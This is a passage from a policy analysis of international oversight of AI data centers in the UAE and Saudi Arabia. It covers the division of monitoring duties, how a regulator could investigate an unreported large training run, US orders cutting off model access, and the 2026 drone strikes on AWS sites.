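The draft defines many terms but not "jurisdiction". Both the UAE and the United States can claim jurisdiction over Microsoft's cluster in Ajman, so the draft could be read as requiring both countries to register it, or as letting each argue that the other should. A missing entry would be harder to spot than a duplicate, which would be easy to identify from the serial numbers.

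At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s would reach the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold in a little over eight minutes and the 10^24 threshold in about 14 hours. Nobody in Abu Dhabi could detect such a run and report it in time. The customer would have to report the run through Microsoft before starting it, so the country with more power over Microsoft should probably be responsible for getting that report.

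A host might also dislike how the draft divides authority. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve each reportable run in writing. The coalition's technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The UAE could be responsible for a site where Chinese officials could veto an American company's work and Emirati officials had no equivalent vote. It couldn't easily refuse to join, because the draft would deny non-members chips that need supervision.

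*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a milder Secure Chips Agreement, which would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity. Participating states could also share limited, aggregated information about data centers and cloud jobs "in their jurisdiction". That phrase has the same ambiguity, which would be harder to notice in aggregated data. If the UAE and the United States both included Ajman in their totals, the combined figure would overstate the world's computing power, and nobody could find the error without the figures for each site.

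*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which chip owners or data center operators, rather than states, would register their chips and locations with a central regulator. Host and home states would then not have to settle which of them declares the chips. But if the owner and operator were different companies, it would have to be decided which one registers. Some government would also still have to punish a company that didn't register.

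A short clause could remove most of the doubt. Each state would declare every covered cluster on its territory, whoever owned or ran it, and clusters that its companies ran in countries outside the agreement. If a host notified the home state that it couldn't make a declaration, the home state would make it instead.

### Hosts that cannot monitor and hosts that have agreed not to

A host may fail to monitor a data center because it lacks the skill or because it has given up the power by agreement. Malaysia's communications commission, for example, would need cloud engineers to understand an operator's usage logs. Luxembourg may have enough engineers, but it has promised not to enter Estonia's data room without consent.

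A host state may be unable to monitor a data center because it lacks the capacity or because it lacks a right of access. If the best inspectors in the world could do the job, then training, equipment or staff on loan from another country would help. If even those inspectors would have to be refused entry, the host needs the other party's consent or a different agreement.

The Basel approach works well for a host that lacks the skill to carry out some monitoring duties. The host tells the home state which duties it can't perform, and the home state does more until the host catches up. For example, the United States could train Malaysian inspectors to check chip identities and carry out joint visits in the meantime. Malaysia would have to agree to the visits, and it should insist on a date for taking over, because the temporary arrangement could otherwise become permanent.

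A host that has given up its right to enter would have to renegotiate or get the guest state to make the declarations, since more training wouldn't help. Saudi Arabia might be in this position if it enacted its draft law on AI hubs and signed an agreement for a private hub. The IAEA's model agreement offers a possible compromise. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as naval propulsion. It must then tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the material, but the IAEA doesn't learn any military secrets. A guest state or a defence ministry could similarly declare how many chips it had without revealing what they were computing.

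Malaysia lacks an import register for a different reason. It could require importers to register their chips but hasn't done so yet, so it needs a new law before any training.

A host that lacks engineers and a host that has promised a foreign government not to monitor a data center can look identical from outside, because neither reports anything. A host might also find the lack of engineers less embarrassing to admit than the promise. A treaty should therefore require each host to disclose any agreement that limits its access, and let the other members decide who will monitor what the host does not.

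### An illustrative division of duties

As an illustration, the table divides monitoring duties by function for a large cluster in the UAE that an American company runs. Neither government has proposed this division. The lead state is responsible for getting the work done, and the supporting state provides evidence that the lead can't easily get.

| Function | Lead state | Supporting state | Information to share |
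|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | UAE | United States | Serial numbers, arrivals, departures and destroyed chips from the UAE; shipment records from the United States |
| Site security | UAE | United States | Audit results, serious faults and repair dates |
| Customer identity | United States | UAE | Names and owners of customers who rent enough chips to perform 10^24 FLOP; Emirati company-ownership records |
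| Training runs above 10^25 FLOP | United States | UAE | Customer, dates, expected total and share done at each site; any chip counts or power readings that don't fit |
| Incident notice | UAE | United States | Time, place, chips or accounts affected, and whether the problem is continuing |

Suppose a company from Singapore rents 8,000 H100s from Microsoft in Ajman for six weeks. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft would report the customer and its plans to the United States, which would pass the information on to the UAE. The UAE would confirm that the chips were there and that the site's electricity use was consistent with the report.

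The lower threshold for customer names is meant to catch customers who split their work between providers. If a company rented 5,500 H100s from Microsoft and another 5,500 from G42 for six weeks, each set could perform only about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The United States would be responsible for checking Microsoft's customers and the UAE for checking G42's, so neither would see a reportable run. By comparing customer names, they would find that the two sets together could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

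If a lead state couldn't carry out its monitoring duties, it would have to notify the other state within a fixed time, say 30 days, and the other state could take over. A lead state that gave no notice would be accepting the duties, as in the 1992 bank standards.

The UAE could object that it would be paying inspectors to guard American technology while the United States controlled the information Emirati officials most lack. To address this, the UAE could choose twenty large accounts a year and see the full evidence behind Microsoft's checks on them. Costs could follow the IAEA's model, in which a member state pays its own expenses but can recover extraordinary ones caused by a specific agency request. The UAE would pay for routine counts, and the United States for any extra inspections it requested.

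American officials could object to relying on Emirati counts because the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the parent company of Microsoft's landlord, and could ask to check a random sample themselves. They could also object to sharing customers' names with a government that has reportedly spied on journalists and activists. The UAE could reply that American agencies can collect foreigners' data from cloud companies without a warrant. Both governments could agree to use the names only for monitoring and to record who looked at them, though neither could be sure that the other's intelligence services would comply.

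Advance notice of training runs would worry customers, because it would reveal a developer's plans to governments that favour other companies. The notice could leave out the model's design and data, but the customer, dates and amount of computing would still help a competitor. Incident notices would also be unpopular. The United States wouldn't want a security flaw widely known before Microsoft had fixed it, and the UAE might not want to admit that someone had stolen chips from a site it had just approved. Both governments might accept a short first notice with few details.

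The hardest objection could come in April 2027 if G42 had become a US company by then. The table would then make the United States, instead of the UAE, the lead on customer identity and large training runs at G42's sites, even though the chips, the staff and most of the customers might be the same. Abu Dhabi would have good reason to refuse. The 1992 bank standards call for supervisors to review how they divide their work when a group's structure changes significantly, and the two governments would be wise to hold such a review before G42 signed any agreement.

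## Handling suspected misuse, conflicting orders and attack

Suppose an engineer at a software contractor calls a regulator in a Gulf state. He tells her that a foreign company has spent ten days training a large model on 10,000 H100s, in a data center that an American company runs in her country. Suppose also that the law there requires the developer and the cloud provider to notify her before any training run of more than 10^25 FLOP, although neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to require notice of large runs. Nobody has notified her. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, so if the engineer is right, the run will cross the threshold in about 19 days.

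### The case in an ordinary cloud region

The regulator can check the site's capacity without alerting the operator or the customer. She can ask the utility how much power the site draws and ask customs what it has imported. If the site draws much less than the 17 to 20 MW that 10,000 H100s need, the engineer is wrong or has named the wrong building. A reading of 60 MW would show only that the run is possible. The operator might turn away an inspector who has no authority to visit under law or licence, but it can't refuse these requests because they go to the utility and customs.

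Next, she asks the operator something it can answer from its billing records, such as which accounts have used more than 5,000 advanced chips continuously for a week. The notification law lets her demand this. The operator may refuse to hand over the customer's code, data or model, and it may object that its records are in the United States. The US bar on giving foreign governments the contents of customers' files generally doesn't cover account and usage records, which weakens that objection. If the operator answers, she gets a reliable figure of about 2.4 million chip-hours but no proof of what the chips were computing.

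To identify the customer, she can demand the account holder's name, payment details and the results of the operator's ownership check, but the operator can only provide information it collected. If the account belongs to a reseller in another country, the reseller may ignore her, and she may learn the name of the company that signed the contract but not the developer's.

She could also ask the customer directly, since the law binds it too, but this would give it a chance to delete files. Her first letter to the operator should therefore demand that it preserve records, including billing, log-ins and network totals, which operators often delete on a schedule. She could also ask for a sealed copy of the account's stored files. Training software normally saves the model every few hours or days, so the copy might include partly trained versions. The operator could reasonably refuse to copy the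 files without a court order. Even if a court orders the copy, it may be unreadable unless the customer provides the keys.

She would normally have to ask the US Justice Department for the contents, because neither Gulf state has a CLOUD Act agreement. The department might refuse, since failing to notify a Gulf regulator isn't a crime in the United States, and a successful request could easily take longer than 19 days. BIS might be quicker if the customer had its headquarters in China or the chips came with licence conditions. But American officials could treat what they know as confidential, and might confirm only that they had heard of the customer.

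Finally, she can restrict the service. She could forbid the operator from giving the account more chips, then order a pause, and suspend the account only if the customer still refused to explain itself. A training run can restart from its last saved version, so a pause does little lasting damage and would be easier for a court to approve. The operator might challenge an order based on one anonymous call. If the operator complied and the site's power use fell by 17 to 20 MW within minutes, she would have good evidence that the job had been running there. The customer could still take its saved model to another country and finish the run.

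### The same case in three other settings

The table assumes that the foreign customer rents from the local company in the sovereign cloud, and that the guest state has let the developer into the data embassy.

| Step | Site under an assurance agreement | Sovereign cloud | Data embassy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm capacity | Power readings and any inventory the local partner holds | Power readings and the local operator's count | Power readings and the agreed equipment list; the guest may refuse entry |
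| Ask the operator | The local partner answers under local law but may cite secrecy terms | The local operator gives usage records; its American supplier may have none | The guest may decline to answer |
| Identify the customer | Results of a stricter customer check | Contract, payments and ownership check | The guest state's name, but perhaps not the developer's |
| Preserve records | Usage records; the companies may resist releasing audit reports | Usage records, access logs and any keys the operator holds | The landlord's power and delivery records only |
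| Seek the home state's help | American officials may already have the facts | Needed only for what the American supplier holds | The guest's help comes first; Washington may know about the chips |
| Restrict service | The operator may have a contractual right to cut the customer off | A local order to a local company | Negotiation, arbitration or ending the agreement |

A company enforcing an assurance agreement could stop the run sooner than the regulator could. If the customer were a Chinese firm at a site like those Microsoft and G42 share, the reported ban on Chinese firms training models would give Microsoft its own reason to act. But the regulator isn't a party to the agreement, so the companies could settle the matter privately or tell Washington first. Her government should ask in advance to receive a copy of any breach notice. She would also need her own power readings, because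 at such a site she might be investigating G42 itself.

A sovereign cloud gives the regulator the best evidence, but only about the cloud's own customers. If the foreign company instead has an ordinary account with the American operator in the same building, the regulator has no better evidence than she would without the sovereign cloud. The Central Bank of the UAE has launched a sovereign cloud for licensed financial institutions with Core42, and experts at Pinsent Masons expect it to bring closer supervisory access. A compute regulator could ask for the same kind of access to usage totals, although a developer with something to hide would probably rent elsewhere.

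A host-state official can't enter a data embassy, seize anything or order the guest to stop. Her strongest evidence would be a meter showing 20 MW at a site that the guest had declared as an archive. She could put the reading to the guest through her foreign ministry and ask for a joint visit. Cutting the power would put her government in breach if it had agreed to a clause like Luxembourg's, which promised Estonia a space in full working order. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that it was "a big ask" to run sensitive workloads in a country that couldn't see them. Before the guest moves in, a host that agrees to this should settle what happens after a suspicious reading.

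### When US law forbids what the host demands

The regulator creates a conflict of laws if she orders the American operator to produce the customer's files. Her country's law may require disclosure while US law forbids it. The operator can try several things before it has to break either law:

- It can offer the account and usage records, which may be all she needs.
- It can ask the customer to agree, because US law lets a provider disclose contents with the customer's consent.
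- It can suggest that she order the customer to produce the files.
- It can refer her to the US Justice Department.
- It can challenge her order in the host's courts.

If the host's orders and US law still conflict, the operator will probably obey US law. US authorities can reach its headquarters, most of its assets and its supply of chips, while the largest fine under the Saudi telecoms law is about $6.6 million. The host can put more pressure on the operator's local employees, who could face prosecution over a decision made at the US headquarters. A careful operator protects them by ensuring that nobody in the country can open customers' files. This is fair to the employees, but it also means that a police search of the local office will find very little. A host that wants to avoid the conflict should write its law to require usage records rather than customers' files.

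### When Washington orders a cut

Conflicts in the other direction can arise with almost no warning. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American AI developer, to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and didn't explain the security concern in detail. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

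Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order was an export control directive and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could get around the models' safeguards. The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign customers had lost access to the models for almost three weeks because of a dispute that did not involve their governments.

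The case shows hosts that Washington can leave a data center running and still cut off the service customers came for. A contract promising 90 days' notice wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic itself didn't have that much time. An operator could more realistically promise to tell the host on the same day, to ask Washington for an exemption for hospitals and emergency services, and to keep customers' own data available. A ministry could also keep an open-source model on the same chips as a fallback. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a provider cut off foreigners while still serving Americans, which would make such an order easier for Washington to issue.

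The evidence is less clear in the best-known sanctions case. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had blocked the email account of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Smith's statement was about the court as a whole, so it doesn't settle who disconnected Khan. A host official worried about sanctions should ask how the operator would treat both her ministry and a single named person.

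Operators also withdraw services without being ordered to. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled a set of services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after *The Guardian* published allegations about the unit's use of its cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and, like every company, decided what to offer its customers. He said the company hadn't opened the customer's files but had found support for parts of the article in evidence such as the ministry's use of cloud storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft was therefore willing to restrict a government customer based on usage information, which is also the kind of evidence a host regulator is most likely to get.

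### Seizing the site or disabling it from abroad

If negotiations fail, the host state still has physical control of the site. It can send police, disconnect the electricity, hold spare parts at customs or seize the servers. An H100 can run without its owner's authorization, so competent engineers could wipe the machines and install new software. They wouldn't have the operator's management systems or the manufacturer's support, and the customers' encrypted files would stay unreadable.

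A country that wants more chips would lose more than it gained by seizing a data center. If the UAE seized Microsoft's three earlier sites, for example, it would probably lose the American chips for a planned campus about thirty times their size. It would also frighten other foreign companies with equipment in the country.

From its headquarters, the operator can cancel the local staff's passwords, suspend accounts, stop software updates and refuse to release encryption keys. The servers would stay in place, but customers couldn't use them. Switching off a whole site would also cut off local banks and hospitals that had done nothing wrong, and governments elsewhere would notice. The host could respond by keeping the equipment, which would cost Microsoft, for example, billions of dollars. If the operator destroyed the only copy of a key, the files encrypted with it would be lost even if the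 two sides soon settled their dispute.

The host and operator therefore both do better with narrow measures. Suspending one account does not affect other customers and is easy to reverse. The two could agree in advance not to shut down a whole site over a dispute about one customer, unless there is immediate danger.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Such agreements don't bind a third country at war. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran struck targets across the Gulf. At about 4:30 p.m. local time, something hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE. AWS first said publicly that "objects" had struck the building, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media.

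Two days later, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported a fuller account from AWS. The company said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it, though some later reports describe all three as direct hits. It also reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from the fire suppression systems. According to Tech Policy Press, several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem had outages.

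AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of one or more data centers. A customer that keeps copies in two zones should survive the loss of either. The attacks damaged two of the three zones in the UAE, so this precaution failed for many customers. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and a second in April, which made the whole region unavailable. By 30 April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months and had stopped billing there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

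On 15 September AWS said that some customer data was gone. In Bahrain, it had exhausted every way of restoring data that customers hadn't moved before the region went down. The damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In the UAE, AWS had permanently lost the data that customers kept only in the zone hit on 1 March, and it was still trying to recover resources in the other two zones, according to its full statement in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Most customers had already restored their operations elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach. AWS hasn't published how much data was lost or how many customers were affected.

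### Who was responsible for defence, notice and recovery

Host governments were responsible for defending the data centers because companies have guards and fences but no air defences, as Emily Harding points out in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Statement's *Middle East* gives a second-hand account that Amazon asked the Emirati and Bahraini governments to protect its sites better, and that Gulf states didn't class data centers as strategic sites. Harding proposes better intelligence sharing with the companies, and government insurance if private policies don't cover war. She also wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on itself. A host might welcome that protection, but a strike on one building in its territory could then start an American military response it didn't control.

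The host also needs to know what a site is used for, because the use affects the site's legal protection. According to the legal analysis in Just Security, Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain began an international armed conflict with both countries, so the law of armed conflict governed the strikes. Under that law, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Iran claimed it hit the Bahrain site for supporting American military and intelligence work. Fortune (2026) reports that Pentagon networks run on commercial cloud infrastructure that also serves banks, but this doesn't establish that the Bahrain site supported such work. A host that can't monitor workloads can't easily confirm or deny a claim like Iran's. It could at least require operators to tell it in confidence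 whether a site serves any country's armed forces.

AWS gave notice mainly through its public status page. In September it said that it had notified the "relevant authorities" in both countries, but it didn't say when. The emergency services knew about the fire before most customers did. The fire department cut both the mains power and the generators, according to Geo News' *AWS outage reported in UAE after unidentified objects struck data centre*, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power. But the operator, unlike a fire officer, can tell a government which banks depend on the building, so a host should ask for a list of essential services at each site before an emergency.

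AWS had to replace the equipment and help customers move, but recovery also depended on customers having their own backups, and some needed a regulator's permission to use them. Emirati banks normally have to keep customer data in the country. By 10 March the central bank was issuing short-term certificates that let them move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). The localisation rules had kept the data within reach of Emirati courts but also left it exposed to Iranian drone strikes. A regulator could allow encrypted foreign backups in peacetime, with the keys kept in the country.

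Governments that run their own data centers have a harder problem because, unlike Amazon, they have no spare regions abroad. Marks told EnterpriseAM that Emirati officials have been at the forefront of discussions about digital embassies for this reason, but no Gulf state has one yet. The UAE and Saudi Arabia may therefore ask another country for the same secrecy that foreign guests want from them.

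### Whether to keep building in the Gulf

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) draws on the attacks to examine which AI systems the United States should allow its companies to put abroad. It lists four risks. Spies or insiders could steal or sabotage a model, and the host could use its legal powers to obtain data or change how a site operates. The host could also gain leverage over American decisions once companies had invested too much to leave. Finally, an enemy could destroy the site. No agreement with the host can guarantee that this won't happen, and even underground halls and air defences may not stop a long campaign of attacks by cheap drones.

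Brookings acknowledges that grid connections, permits and local opposition slow construction in the United States. It doesn't conclude that companies should build only there, and it wants to match each kind of work to suitable countries. The paper begins a nine-month project, so it doesn't yet estimate how likely the risks are. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helps fund the project, and Google has a commercial interest in where governments let it build.

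The list also looks different from the Gulf's perspective. Brookings counts legal access as a risk, but the regulator needed that access to investigate the training run. Foreign users can also be the dependent party, as those using Fable 5 found in June.

*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran's attacks didn't change the reasons for building in the Gulf, which are state money, cheap energy and location. A round trip from South Asia to a Gulf data center takes about 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 for one on the US East Coast. Soliman also thinks the sites can be defended. By 6 May, air defences had stopped about 93% of the 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of the 5,208 drones Iran had launched.

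Those rates are impressive but less reassuring for data centers than Soliman suggests. The remaining 5% was 253 drones, and in March two direct hits and a near miss were enough to damage three sites. He was also writing in May, before AWS disclosed the permanent losses. He does accept that Iranian strikes on Gulf power plants would be much more dangerous, since the region's main attraction is its electricity.

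Investors haven't pulled out. The Middle East had about 1 GW of data center capacity and another 2.2 GW under construction, according to figures from the property firm JLL quoted by EnterpriseAM. The asset manager Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund will go ahead. But OpenAI, which was expected to lease a fifth of the UAE's 5 GW campus, hadn't signed by September, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

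Soliman's case is strongest for serving models, because users notice delays and an operator that loses a site can send their requests elsewhere. Training doesn't need to be near users, so it gains little from the Gulf's location. Soliman's main remedy, spreading capacity over many smaller sites with spare power and cooling, also suits serving better, because a large training run usually needs its chips close together. If a drone destroyed the hall where the developer under the regulator's suspicion was training its model, the developer could restart from a saved copy only if it had stored one elsewhere and could find another 10,000 chips.
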